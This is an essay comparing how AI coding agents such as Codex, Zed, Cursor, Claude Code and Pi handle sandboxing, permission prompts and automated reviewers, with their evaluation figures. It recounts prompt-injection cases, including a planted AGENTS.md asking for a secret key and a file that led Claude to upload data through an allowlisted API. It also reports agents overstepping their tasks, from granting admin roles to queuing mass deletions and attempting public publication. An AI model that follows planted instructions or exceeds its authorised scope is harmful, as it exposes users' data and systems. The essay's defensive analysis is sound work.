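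For a long time the choice was also rather coarse. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) write in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that Codex users had to pick between a default that needed frequent human approval and full access with little oversight. They work at OpenAI and were introducing an automated reviewer for requests to leave the sandbox. That gave them a reason to stress the old default's drawbacks, though they were also criticizing their own company's product. The optional reviewer changes who answers the requests, but OpenAI says it does not itself add writable folders or turn on network access.

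### Why Zed switched sandboxing on for everyone

Zed made sandboxing the default in version 1.14, released in August 2026. Its developers had seen some users approve every action by hand, losing much of the benefit of automation. Others had run the agent in YOLO mode, risking serious damage to their own machines and any others reachable over the network. The developers say they don't know how to make an agent reliably judge what its user would want, and they regard a sandbox as the best constraint until someone does.

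They also considered relying on instructions. Telling an agent to leave certain files alone often works, but it offers little protection against prompt injection. In Zed's example, a stranger's proposed change to an open-source project includes an edited AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions for agents. The edited file tells the reviewing agent to upload a secret key. Zed's default network block stops the upload, much as Codex cloud's does in the bug-report example.

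When a task needs extra privileges, the agent can request them temporarily. The user sees which privileges the agent wants and its reason for wanting them. The list of privileges is more useful than the reason, because the agent writes the reason and a hijacked agent can write a convincing one.

Zed's sandbox does not protect every user. On Windows, it works only in shells that run through WSL, Microsoft's system for running Linux inside Windows. It also covers only Zed's own agent, so users who connect another company's agent to the editor get only that agent's protections, if it has any.

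### What the products do now

Cursor began close to this view but has since moved partly towards automated review. According to Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing*, when the sandbox was introduced in version 2.0, commands had no network access and the agent needed the user's approval to leave the sandbox. By November 2026, Cursor's *Run Modes* described looser rules. Sandboxed commands can reach a long built-in list of sites, including github.com and google.com. If a command fails because of the sandbox, the agent can rerun it outside, and a classifier reviews the rerun in place of the user. Cursor made this mode its recommended default on 29 May 2026, and it warns that the classifier can allow calls the user would have blocked.

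The table gives the defaults for local sessions in eight products. The last column shows who decides whether the agent may do something the default doesn't allow.

| Product | Source and date | Sandbox for shell commands | Who decides on riskier actions |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Codex | Vaughan, August 2026 | On, with no network | The user |
| Zed | Zed, August 2026 | On, with no network, except in ordinary Windows shells | The user |
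| Cursor | Cursor, November 2026 | On where the command can run in it, with a built-in list of permitted sites | An automated reviewer, sometimes followed by the user |
| Claude Code | Anthropic, October 2026 | Off, but available | An automated reviewer |
| Gemini CLI | Barbaste and colleagues, July 2026 | Off according to Zhong and colleagues, but available | The user |
| Mistral Vibe | Barbaste and colleagues, July 2026 | None | The user, except for simple read-only commands |
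| OpenCode | Barbaste and colleagues, July 2026 | None | The user for files outside the project and `.env` files, otherwise nobody |
| Pi | Barbaste and colleagues, July 2026 | None | Nobody |

Only three of the eight agents start shell commands in a sandbox, and of those only Codex and Zed also have a human decide at the sandbox boundary. The July rows may already be out of date. OpenCode, for instance, had a second permission engine in its code that denies actions by default, which would reverse its current approach.

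Comparisons of these products go out of date quickly. *YOLO Mode*, published by Docker, which sells sandboxes, lists `--full-auto` as Codex's switch for approving everything. OpenAI's documentation from June 2026 describes the option as a preset that kept the sandbox on and had Codex ask for approval before acting outside it. By the end of August, the option had been removed from Codex.

### Hard limits first, productivity second

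*--dangerously-skip-permissions*, a January 2026 LessWrong post named after Claude Code's bypass option, makes a more personal case for restriction. It observes that people who work on AI safety often let coding agents run without any restrictions, and argues that this sets a bad standard.

The author largely accepts the common defence that agents are not dangerous yet, as of January 2026, and says that someone who runs Claude autonomously will probably be fine. But the author worries about habits. If models improve a little every two months, there is no obvious day to stop and reconsider, so a user can drift into much greater risk without ever deciding to. The author therefore recommends that users write down now what loss they would accept, such as a small chance of losing all their files, so that they notice when a newer agent could do something worse.

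Another defence is that the benefits outweigh the risks. The author agrees that the benefits are large and expects them to grow, but doubts that anyone can weigh the two properly, because the benefits are easy to count while the risks stay invisible until something goes wrong. Both also come from the same abilities, so a more useful agent is more dangerous. The post recommends setting hard limits on the blast radius and then getting as much work as possible done within them.

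Let B be the benefit of a set of permissions, D the worst damage they allow and p the chance of that damage. An ordinary cost-benefit calculation maximises B − p × D, whereas the post's rule maximises B among the settings for which D stays below some limit L. The rule doesn't need p, which nobody knows, but the user has to choose L, and the post gives no method for doing so. Because a low enough L would forbid almost any useful agent, the user still has to weigh damage against benefit when setting the limit.

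The author also argues that today's permission settings matter because an agent far short of superintelligence can still run malicious code or steal private information. The author says that ignoring these risks, on the fatalistic view that only a future superintelligence matters, is like leaving asbestos in the roof because a nuclear-armed state threatens the country.

It is less clear how well a hard limit will hold up as models improve. One commenter argues that coding agents are already nearly as good as human experts at finding security flaws, and would not trust even a virtual machine on a computer that matters. If that is right, a boundary that was adequate for last year's model may need strengthening for this year's. The post is also written for users, not vendors. Another commenter runs Claude Code with permissions skipped inside a container, which follows the author's advice without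 a restrictive default. The post therefore supports such a default only if many users won't build that container themselves.

### Is a restrictive default paternalistic?

Users can turn off default restrictions, which is the usual reply to professional programmers who may resent being treated as if they can't judge risks on their own machines. A product has to start in some state, and an unrestricted default also makes a decision for users, who may not know about it. Users can get more access without giving up all protection, since Codex, for example, lets them add a single writable folder or permit a single website.

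A few limits remain even after a user opts out. According to Barbaste and colleagues, Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, refuses a short list of commands even in YOLO mode, including wiping the disk and deleting everything from the root folder down. This is paternalism in the strict sense, but it blocks things that hardly anybody wants an agent to do. Fixed limits more often come from employers. In Cursor, an employer's administrators can decide which modes staff may use, and an employee may then be unable to opt out, though the employer usually has its own code and customer data to protect.

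The reply works only if the user really makes the choice. In *Run mode not respected*, Boudreaux complained on Cursor's forum that an "Enable Auto-review" checkbox had changed the run mode for all of the agent's work without proper consent. Cursor's staff answered that the checkbox was an intentional nudge to introduce the new mode. A person who ticks a box while trying to get one command to run has barely made an explicit choice about risk. Supporters of this view should object to such nudges even when they lead to a setting the vendor considers safer.

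### Does an offer to leave the sandbox make it hollow?

Escalation is the more serious difficulty. When the harness offers to rerun a failed command outside the sandbox, the user may approve just to get on with the work. An attacker can exploit this by writing code that deliberately fails when it detects a sandbox. If users approve the rerun every time a restriction matters, the default protects very little.

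The sandbox still protects against actions that the user is never asked to approve. For example, if a test script quietly tries to add a line to the shell's start-up file, the sandbox refuses the write. If the script ignores the error, the tests finish normally and the harness has no reason to offer a rerun outside the sandbox. The sandbox also protects against many accidents, such as a clean-up command with the wrong path, provided the agent notices its mistake and doesn't ask to run the command again. And because the harness can run routine commands in the sandbox without asking, a request to leave it stands out more than it would among dozens of prompts.

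Users can refuse in advance the offer to run a failed command outside the sandbox. Codex's `never` policy keeps failed commands inside it, and Claude Code's `allowUnsandboxedCommands` setting controls whether they may run outside it instead. These options are most useful for unattended work, when no one is there to judge a request. But users have to know about them, and a good default should not require that.

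A better remedy is to make each escalation narrower. If a command can only run inside or outside the sandbox, a user who wants a package installer to reach one website must also let its scripts edit the start-up file and delete documents. Zed's agent requests specific privileges, so the user can grant network access and keep the limits on writing files. The installer's scripts could still send out anything they can read.

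## The case that isolation is the user's own responsibility

Some developers would rather keep the harness simple than build in a sandbox that allows escalation. They want the user to run the whole agent inside a boundary that the harness cannot open. Pi, the clearest example, has no sandbox, doesn't ask before running commands, and runs every command with the access rights of whoever started Pi.

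Pi's creator, Mario Zechner, explained its design in *What I learned building an opinionated and minimal coding agent* (2025). He had grown tired of Claude Code, which kept gaining features he didn't use and changed its built-in instructions with every release. He wanted a small harness whose every step he could inspect. Pi gives the model four tools, for reading, writing and editing files and for running shell commands. Zechner left out permission checks to keep Pi small, but he also had a security argument for omitting them.

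### Zechner's argument

Zechner starts from the premise that a useful coding agent can read private data, run code and use the network, a combination similar to the lethal trifecta. Because the agent can write new code at any time, a check that blocks one way of sending the data out leaves others open. He therefore calls the security measures in other coding agents "mostly security theater".

Zechner then considers taking away one ability, network access. He thinks cutting it off entirely where the agent runs is the only way to stop data from leaving, but that doing so makes the agent "mostly useless". An allowlist of domains would keep some access, but he says attackers can get around it. He also rejects a design by Simon Willison in which one model reads untrusted text and a separate model controls the tools. Willison himself called it "pretty bad", and Zechner adds that it is very complicated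 to build.

Zechner says everybody already runs agents in bypass mode because they can't get productive work done otherwise, so he openly made it Pi's only mode. Users who are uncomfortable with full access can run Pi in a container or choose another tool. They can also start Pi with only its tools for reading and searching files, though Zechner predicts they won't be happy with that.

This case does not depend on agents being reliable. Zechner acknowledges that Pi is open to prompt injection even without a web search tool, since it can read files and download pages with `curl`. Zechner also warned, in a 2026 essay that Willison discusses, that agents' mistakes accumulate much faster than a person's when nobody is watching.

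### Why bypass mode is productive

*Designing agentic loops* (Willison, 2025) describes coding agents as brute-force tools. Given a clear goal and a way to check the result, an agent tries one solution after another until something works. Upgrading a library might take a dozen rounds of editing and testing. If each round needs approval, the agent makes no progress while its user is at lunch. Willison therefore objects to approvals mainly because they make agents much worse at solving problems, and less because they are tedious.

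Willison gave examples in a talk published as *Living dangerously with Claude* (2025), where he said that Claude Code in bypass mode "feels like a completely different product". He had used it to finish three side projects in 48 hours. In one, Claude Code worked out how to run a new text-recognition model on an unusual Nvidia computer. This took 40 minutes and three further prompts, while he had breakfast and worked on other things. In another, it got a 2001 program written in Perl and C to run in a web browser.

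These examples support using bypass mode inside isolation more strongly than using it without isolation. The text-recognition project ran in a fresh Docker container. The other two began in Anthropic's cloud version of Claude Code, although one later moved to Willison's laptop.

In the same talk, Willison argued that nobody should use bypass mode, because anyone who can get text in front of the model may control what it does next. He resolved the contradiction by limiting bypass mode to a sandbox, preferably on someone else's computer. He likes GitHub Codespaces, which rents out development containers. An agent that goes wrong there might leak the project's code or push bad code to the project's repository, but it can't access the files on his laptop.

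For tasks that need a password or access key, Willison suggests giving the agent credentials for a test system, and setting a tight budget if those credentials allow it to spend money. When he once wanted Claude Code to deploy repeated versions of an application on the hosting service Fly.io, he created a separate organisation there with a $5 budget. He gave the agent a key that worked only within that organisation, so it could experiment freely without exceeding the budget.

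Willison disagrees with Zechner about the default. In March 2026, he wrote that he still wanted his coding agents "to run in a robust sandbox by default", with fixed limits on files and network connections.

### What a boundary chosen by the user does better

Claude Code's built-in sandbox leaves out file tools, connected tool servers and automatic scripts. A container or virtual machine around the whole agent covers these too, which is why Anthropic tells users to always run bypass mode inside one.

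This arrangement also deals with the escalation problem. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) describes the first version of Claude Cowork, the company's desktop agent for general office work. The entire agent ran inside a virtual machine, and no part of it had the authority to grant an exception.

Users also know which of their data matter. Most of Willison's code is already public, so a leaked project folder would do him little harm and he can leave the network open. A developer at a bank probably can't, but the harness may have little basis for distinguishing the two folders. By August 2026, Willison was looking for productive ways to run agents without any data or tools that could cause harm. It is hard to see how a vendor could identify those data and tools for every project.

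Zechner's charge of security theatre also raises the problem of false confidence. A user who trusts a weak filter may leave production passwords in the project folder that they might have moved if they knew there was no protection. Willison says he doesn't trust lists of approved command patterns at all and would rather assume that a command can do anything its process is allowed to do.

Whether a protection backfires in this way depends on how strong it is. If it stops a share s of harmful actions, but users who trust it expose themselves to k times as many, total harm is multiplied by (1 − s) × k. The protection therefore makes things worse only if k is greater than 1/(1 − s). A filter that stops a fifth of harmful actions backfires once users take more than 1.25 times the risk, while for a sandbox that stops four fifths the threshold is five times. These shares are invented, and Zechner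 gives no evidence about how users respond. Still, based on this calculation, false confidence seems to be a serious objection to command filters and a much weaker one to a sandbox that the operating system enforces.

### What Pi's maintainers now advise

Pi's current safety guidance is more cautious than Zechner's post. Pi's maintainers tell users to treat commands from the model as untrusted, and call running the whole program inside a container, virtual machine or sandbox "usually the strongest practical option". They warn that neither watching the agent work nor reviewing its changes afterwards creates a security boundary.

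Before loading most settings and extensions from a project folder, Pi now asks whether the user trusts that project. This stops a downloaded project from silently running its own extensions when Pi starts. The question doesn't limit what the agent does afterwards, and Pi loads instruction files such as AGENTS.md even if the user refuses.

The maintainers' security policy generally excludes reports about prompt injection or the missing sandbox. A report counts if it shows that someone could cross an existing privilege boundary or gain access that the local user didn't already have. This is consistent with the design, since the maintainers don't claim to provide a sandbox and so don't treat its absence as a vulnerability.

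For someone who already uses Docker, the basic setup is short. Pi's instructions include a file of about ten lines that describes the container, a command to build it and another to start Pi inside it. The second command gives the container access to the project folder and the access key for the model's provider. The user's SSH keys and other documents stay outside the container.

However, that command sets no network limits, so a hijacked agent could still send out the project's code and the provider key. The result resembles the "write and read limits" column in the earlier table about a malicious package. Docker Sandboxes can keep the real provider key on the host, but only if the user sets this up before creating the sandbox. Logging in from inside the sandbox writes a real credential there.

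In *A Pi setup with permission, sandbox, and auto-review*, the Pi user ptgamr points out that a container becomes awkward when the project itself relies on Docker or on other services running on the host. The obvious fix, giving the container access to the host's Docker socket, would effectively give the agent control of the whole machine.

### An agent can work while its commands are offline

An agent and the commands it runs can have separate network connections, but Zechner's claim that an agent is mostly useless without a network treats them as one thing. In Codex, as Wiesen describes it, the harness on the user's laptop exchanges messages with a model in the cloud, while the commands that the model requests run in a local sandbox. By default, those commands have no internet access, but the model can still read test results and suggest edits.

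Anthropic ended up with a similar arrangement for Cowork. When the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, any startup failure made Cowork unusable. The company moved the agent's loop outside and kept code execution inside, so Claude could still respond and help fix the fault. Anthropic reports that this had minimal impact on security, because the virtual machine still controlled which files and network addresses the code could reach.

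Pi users can do this too. In November 2026, Willison announced three sandbox servers, built with the research lab Prime Radiant, that run an agent's code while the agent stays outside. They work with Pi, Claude Code and Codex. Each has an optional network allowlist and can make authenticated requests without exposing the real password to the agent.

An agent whose commands run offline can't install a new package or test against a remote service, but it can edit code and run tests with libraries that are already installed. "Mostly useless" is therefore an exaggeration for fixing bugs in an established program, but it is much closer to the truth for Willison's text-recognition project, where most of the job was finding and installing the right software.

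An allowlist is the usual compromise for tasks like that. OpenAI uses one for its own staff. Its policy lets Codex connect to expected destinations, blocks some others, and requires approval for unfamiliar sites.

Zechner is right that attackers can get around allowlists. Cowork's allowlist had to include api.anthropic.com because the product doesn't work without it. Someone outside Anthropic reported that a file containing hidden instructions and an attacker's access key could exploit this. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy let the upload through because the address was approved. Anthropic now also checks the key and rejects any except the session's own.

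This weakness matters more when the whole agent is inside the boundary, as Pi's maintainers recommend. Pi then has to contact its model from inside the container, so the user can't turn the network off completely unless the model runs locally. Isolating only the commands avoids that problem but leaves extensions outside the boundary. To get both benefits, Anthropic suggests running Claude Code in a container and turning on its command sandbox there as well. Pi has no sandbox of its own, so its users would have to find a second layer elsewhere.

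### Imperfect limits still reduce harm

Zechner's argument about the network concerns stolen data, but an agent can also do damage in other ways. A limit on writing files would have saved the home folder in the earlier tilde example, even with the network fully open. Even if no check can prevent theft, it doesn't follow that checks on deletion are useless.

Partial limits help against data theft too. To exploit the hole in Cowork's allowlist, an attacker needed an account on a permitted site that accepts uploads, whereas on an open network any server would do. Some attackers will meet that requirement, but others won't, and an agent is unlikely to send data to such an account by mistake.

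Zechner's advice to use a container also implies that partial limits are worth having. An agent in a container with an open network can still leak the project, but this is clearly better than running Pi with access to everything. The claim that agents cannot be made perfectly safe therefore doesn't settle the remaining disagreement about who should set up the limits.

### Why "everybody does it" is a poor reason for a default

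Zechner says that everybody uses bypass mode and Willison says that most people run it without isolation, but neither gives any figures. Many Claude Code users have written rules to allow certain commands, so they had presumably kept their permission prompts.

Even if the claim were true, people may have chosen bypass mode because the alternatives were bad. When Wiesen joined the Codex team in September 2025, Codex had no sandbox on Windows. Users there could either approve nearly every command, including those that only read files, or give Codex full access. Someone who chose full access had shown that they disliked constant prompts, but they might have been happy with a sandbox that seldom interrupted them.

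A common habit can also be dangerous for a long time before it causes harm. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) discusses an essay by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, which applies the sociologist Diane Vaughan's idea that organisations come to treat breaking a safety rule as normal when they get away with it. Some people partly blame this pattern for the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Rehberger thinks AI companies are making the same error by mistaking the absence of a successful attack for good security. If nearly everyone runs agents without limits, more people are at risk, which is at least as good a reason to add protection as to leave it out.

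### Three meanings of "the user's responsibility"

Saying that isolation is the user's own responsibility can mean that users should be free to choose how an agent is isolated, that they are best placed to choose, or that they are to blame if they choose badly. The evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others.

#### Freedom to choose

The claim that isolation is the user's own responsibility is the easiest to accept, because programmers already run powerful tools on their own machines and nobody has to use Pi. A sandbox that users can turn off respects the same freedom, though, so the claim supports offering an unrestricted option but doesn't show that it should be the default.

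The argument from freedom is also weaker when other people bear the risk. Willison's list of the dangers of unattended bypass mode includes attacks that use the victim's computer to attack somebody else. A developer's laptop may also hold an employer's code or the records of customers who had no say in how the agent ran.

#### The ability to choose well

Users usually know best which files and accounts matter, but even a competent programmer could easily miss a way that isolation can fail. For example, to run Claude Code in Anthropic's sandbox runtime, users have to make Claude Code's configuration folder writable. Anthropic warns that unless they separately protect some of the files in that folder, a session can save settings that run outside the sandbox the next time Claude Code starts.

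Experience doesn't prevent every mistake either. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher emailed a colleague a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions, and the colleague ran it. The steps included a hidden request to send the user's Amazon cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 repeat runs. Because the instruction came from the user, the company concluded that only limits on network access and readable files would have stopped this.

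People without technical training are less equipped to take on this responsibility. Anthropic considers the typical Claude Code user able to judge a shell command but doesn't expect the same of office workers using Cowork, so it gave Cowork an isolated environment from the start. This distinction between users is harder to maintain once a developer's tool becomes part of another product. Willison notes that OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, uses Pi's framework. Someone who installs such a product may never see Pi's safety guidance and may not know that they had a choice about isolation.

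A more sensible division of labour would be based on what each side knows. The vendor would supply a working sandbox, and the user would decide which folders, credentials and websites the agent can access. This would keep the best part of Zechner's argument without leaving agents unprotected by default.

#### Blame for choosing badly

People who freely make a choice aren't always to blame for it, because they may have had poor information or no good alternative. The Windows users who gave Codex full access because OpenAI hadn't yet built a sandbox for Windows deserve less blame than someone who turns off a working sandbox to save a few seconds.

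Pi's clear warnings shift some responsibility to its users. A programmer who reads them and then runs Pi on a machine with live database passwords can't reasonably claim not to have been warned. But the security policy's exclusion of the missing sandbox mainly defines which bugs people should report. It can't establish who is at fault when files disappear, just as Amazon couldn't establish fault by blaming "user error" after an incident involving its own coding agent.

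Responsibility also depends on what a vendor could reasonably have done. A built-in sandbox takes a lot of work to build and maintain, and a small open-source project like Pi has fewer people to do it than OpenAI or Anthropic. The lack of a sandbox is therefore easier to excuse in Pi than in an agent that a large company sells to millions of people.

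## The case for an automated reviewer as the default

Both views so far rely on limits that the vendor or the user sets in advance. Supporters of an automated reviewer argue that such limits are often wrong, because the same command can be harmless in one session and destructive in another. Deleting a branch (a separate line of work on the same code) from a shared server is routine if the user asked for that particular branch to be deleted, but an agent told only to "clean up old branches" may delete a colleague's work. A sandbox that allows connections to the server treats the two deletions alike. A person could tell them apart, but someone who has answered forty prompts that day may not read the next one.

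Under the third view, a second model therefore makes the decision. It compares each risky action with what the user asked for and blocks whatever the user hasn't authorised.

Anthropic describes three actions that its reviewer stopped inside the company. When asked to set up read-only access to billing data, Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control. In a long session, Claude tried to stop processes across about two thousand groups of containers, and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. After a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Anthropic picked these examples to promote the feature, but they involve damage that file and network limits handle poorly, because an agent that is allowed to change cloud permissions can also grant the wrong ones.

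Supporters also argue that constant approval requests make people less safe. Trębacz and colleagues report that some Codex users switch to full access and others approve commands they don't understand. A sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command that begins with `python`. One settings file always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, so the agent could start a second Codex without prompts or a sandbox.

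### How the default spread

Anthropic released auto mode, the setting that turns on its reviewer, as a research preview on 24 March 2026 and made it available to all Claude Code users on 10 July. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise customers and people who use Claude through a cloud provider had to opt in until late September, when Anthropic extended the default to terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan and provider. The company has largely stopped charging for the reviewer's extra computation, which removes one reason to turn it off.

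The auto mode default has exceptions. According to Anthropic, organisations that use its configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, still start in Manual mode, and administrators elsewhere can turn auto mode off. People who had already chosen another default keep it, though Claude Code may ask them once whether to switch. Sessions that a script starts also begin in Manual mode. Since nobody is there to answer prompts in these sessions, Claude Code blocks anything that needs approval unless the user has set up a rule or program to approve it.

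On 22 October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the same default to most of its other Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans, starting the following week. It promised to email Enterprise administrators before changing their default.

### How Claude Code's reviewer works

#### Actions that skip the reviewer

Claude Code applies the user's own rules first. A rule that forbids an action still blocks it, and a narrow rule that allows `npm test` still lets that command run. In auto mode, Claude Code ignores broader allow rules, such as one that allows every Python command. Anthropic says many users had written such rules for convenience, and these rules would let the most dangerous commands skip the reviewer.

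Claude Code runs read-only actions without review, along with most edits to files in the project folder. The user can inspect those edits through version control, and checking each one would slow down ordinary coding. Reads outside the project also run without review, although Claude Code now asks the user before the first one.

Almost everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests, calls to connected tools and changes to files outside the project. The agent sometimes hands part of a task to a subagent, a second agent that it starts itself. The reviewer checks the subagent's instructions before it starts, each risky action it takes, and its work at the end. Without the first check, the subagent's instructions would look like a user's request, even if the user had never wanted the task done.

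#### A fast check and a slower one

In the design Anthropic described in March, the reviewer first answers yes or no without reasoning, and it is instructed to block when in doubt. Most actions pass this check. If it flags an action, the same model examines the same material again, reasoning step by step before it decides.

Claude Code blocks an action only if both checks flag it. The second check can therefore clear harmless actions that the first one flagged, but it can also clear dangerous ones. The table gives Anthropic's March results.

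| | Harmless actions wrongly blocked | Overeager actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Sample | 10,000 real actions | 52 real actions | 1,000 generated attempts |
| First check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

By these figures, of the actions the first check flagged, the second allowed about 95% of the harmless ones but also about 11% of the overeager ones. Anthropic accepted the extra misses because a reviewer that wrongly blocks one action in twelve would soon annoy users as much as the prompts it replaced.

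#### What the reviewer sees

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user approved something earlier. It removes tool output because planted instructions arrive there. In the earlier example of a file with instructions to post stored passwords "for validation", the reviewer receives the command that sends passwords to an outside address but not the file, and nothing in the user's request supports that command.

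The drawback is that the reviewer can't tell where a detail came from. If the agent cancels job abc123, it may have found that ID in a list of the user's jobs or made it up. Anthropic tested two alternatives. When it also gave the reviewer the agent's messages and tool output, the reviewer did worse on overeager actions, perhaps because a longer transcript is harder to read. When it gave the reviewer only the tool calls, the reviewer missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for.

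Anthropic has since given the reviewer the project's CLAUDE.md file of standing instructions. Before a command that could discard uncommitted work, Claude Code also runs `git status` and passes the reviewer the result, which shows whether there is any such work to lose.

A separate program scans tool output before the agent reads it and adds a warning if the text looks like an attempted hijack. To succeed, a planted instruction therefore has to get past the scan, mislead the agent, and lead to an action that the reviewer classifies as authorised.

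#### What counts as permission

The reviewer works from a list of actions to block by default. The list had just over twenty rules in March and now has several dozen. The rules cover deploying to production, turning off logging, deleting files that existed before the session, and starting another agent with its safeguards off. By default, the reviewer trusts only the project folder and the servers already linked to it, and administrators can add others.

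A user can override many of these blocks, but only with specific wording. A force push replaces a branch's history on the server and can erase other people's work. According to Anthropic, telling the agent "you can force-push" isn't enough to allow one, because the user also has to name the branch. The permission normally covers one action.

Users can also add restrictions by telling the agent, say, not to push code. The reviewer then blocks pushes until the user lifts the restriction. But it finds the restriction by rereading the conversation each time, so the restriction can be lost when the harness condenses a long session. Zhong and colleagues described the same failure in agents. Anthropic advises users to write a fixed rule for any restriction that must always apply.

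#### When the reviewer blocks an action

When Claude Code blocks an action, it tells the agent why and instructs it to find a safer way to continue, not a way around the restriction. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it goes back to asking the user. Users can't change these thresholds. If the session has nobody to ask, current versions refuse the action and let the agent continue, whereas the March version ended the session.

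The limit on consecutive blocks matters because an agent may try several routes to the same harmful result. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one of three attempts would succeed about 43% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since a reviewer that blocks an action as unauthorised will probably block a slight variation of it too. Still, a miss rate for single actions may understate the risk from a persistent agent.

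### What the March samples can show

The 10,000 harmless actions came from Anthropic employees, whose projects and habits may differ from other people's. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, an agent that takes 200 actions a day would be wrongly blocked slightly less than once a day on average. These blocks matter most on long unattended runs.

The overeager sample is the most realistic of the three and by far the smallest. The 17% miss rate is about nine of the 52 actions, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out actions that nobody noticed, because Anthropic collected only those that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards. Anthropic also used this sample to tune the first check, which probably makes the results look somewhat better than they would on new cases.

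The reviewer missed 5.7% of the 1,000 data leaks. This figure is more precise, but it comes from a less realistic test. Anthropic generated the leaks, many of which used disguised commands, so the miss rate measures how well the reviewer recognises the kinds of leaks its developers thought of.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed change to shared code), and the reviewer would treat this as permission for a force push. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no change that helped more than it hurt. These errors are a serious weakness because the main argument for using a reviewer instead of a fixed boundary is that it can infer what the user wanted.

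Anthropic says that whether 17% is acceptable depends on what the reviewer replaces. The reviewer is a large improvement for people who would otherwise run in bypass mode, but arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every prompt carefully. When the company wrote this, auto mode was optional, and the people turning it on probably included many who were tired of prompts. Now that auto mode is the default, it also applies to careful users who never chose it.

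### Harm in flagged sessions

In an experiment, the reviewer caught far more dangerous commands than 1,053 paid testers did. Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action.

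Anthropic counted a score of 7 or more as production-level harm, such as deleting rows from a live database. Harm of this severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the reviewer. The rate was lower with the reviewer at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Anthropic didn't publish how many sessions it graded or how often its system flagged each type. If the system flagged sessions with the reviewer more than 2.6 times as often as sessions without it (6.3 divided by 2.4), serious harm would have been more common overall with the reviewer. There is no reason to think this happened, but the published figures don't rule it out.

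The people in the two groups also differed, because users chose their own mode. Developers working on live systems, whose mistakes would do more damage under any setting, may have been more likely to keep manual approval. The comparison is encouraging and, unlike the synthetic tests, comes from real work. But it is weak evidence that the reviewer caused the difference, and the company that graded the sessions also sells the product.

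### Two outside tests

#### Apollo Research

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the reviewer in a two-week pilot. Its staff inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and checked whether the reviewer would block them. According to Anthropic, Apollo shared some successful attacks, and Anthropic then strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a repository is public.

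Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never received. The reviewer caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Because Anthropic hadn't seen these attacks, the drop is good evidence that the reviewer improved generally and didn't just learn the examples Apollo had shared. The 7% rate is a poor guide to everyday use, because the attacks were designed to expose weaknesses and Anthropic says they were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

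Neither company says who paid for the pilot. Apollo sells a monitoring product for AI agents and plans to offer similar tests to other developers, so it also benefits if the exercise looks useful. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) presents the pilot mainly as a way to develop a testing method. It leaves some basic questions open, such as what it means for a user to authorise an action during a task lasting days, and whether to block a risky change when the agent writes it or only when something runs or publishes it. Blocking early would stop many harmless drafts, but blocking late leaves the reviewer fewer chances to catch the problem.

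#### Trajectory Labs

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, using 72 scenarios that Trajectory Labs wrote, kept from Anthropic, and ran ten times each. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as financial fraud or the theft of private data. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models with the reviewer on. The success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, with its own automatic reviewer, was 5.83%.

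The result is weaker evidence for Claude Code's reviewer than it may seem. In bypass mode, which runs without the reviewer, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. The models resisted almost every attack on their own, so the reviewer had very little left to stop. In Codex, the success rate fell from 19.03% with full access to 5.83%, but full access turns off the sandbox as well as the reviewer, so the fall combines the effects of both safeguards.

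With zero successes in 720 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4% at 95% confidence, if all the attempts were independent. But the ten runs of each scenario have a lot in common. If only the 72 scenarios count as independent, the upper limit rises to about 4%. Both limits apply only to attacks like the ones in the test. Trajectory Labs had developed those attacks against an older Claude model, whereas a determined attacker would adapt them to the current one. The comparison with Codex may also be out of date, because OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results.

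Willison agreed that a reviewer is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but wanted more independent confirmation of the prompt-injection result. Later that month, Willison (2026) relayed an outside researcher's report of a successful attack on auto mode and endorsed the advice to run unattended agents in a sandbox. Ji, Li and colleagues had already found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic's on deliberately ambiguous tasks (*Measuring the Permission Gate*, 2026). They attribute the difference to the workload.

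### A reviewer on top of a sandbox

Codex's optional reviewer leaves the sandbox in place and decides only on requests to go beyond it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". In the earlier example, where an agent needs the network to install a package, the reviewer would decide on the request instead of the user.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Under manual approval, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone. OpenAI notes that the proportions depend on the task and on how the user configured the sandbox.

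#### What each arrangement misses

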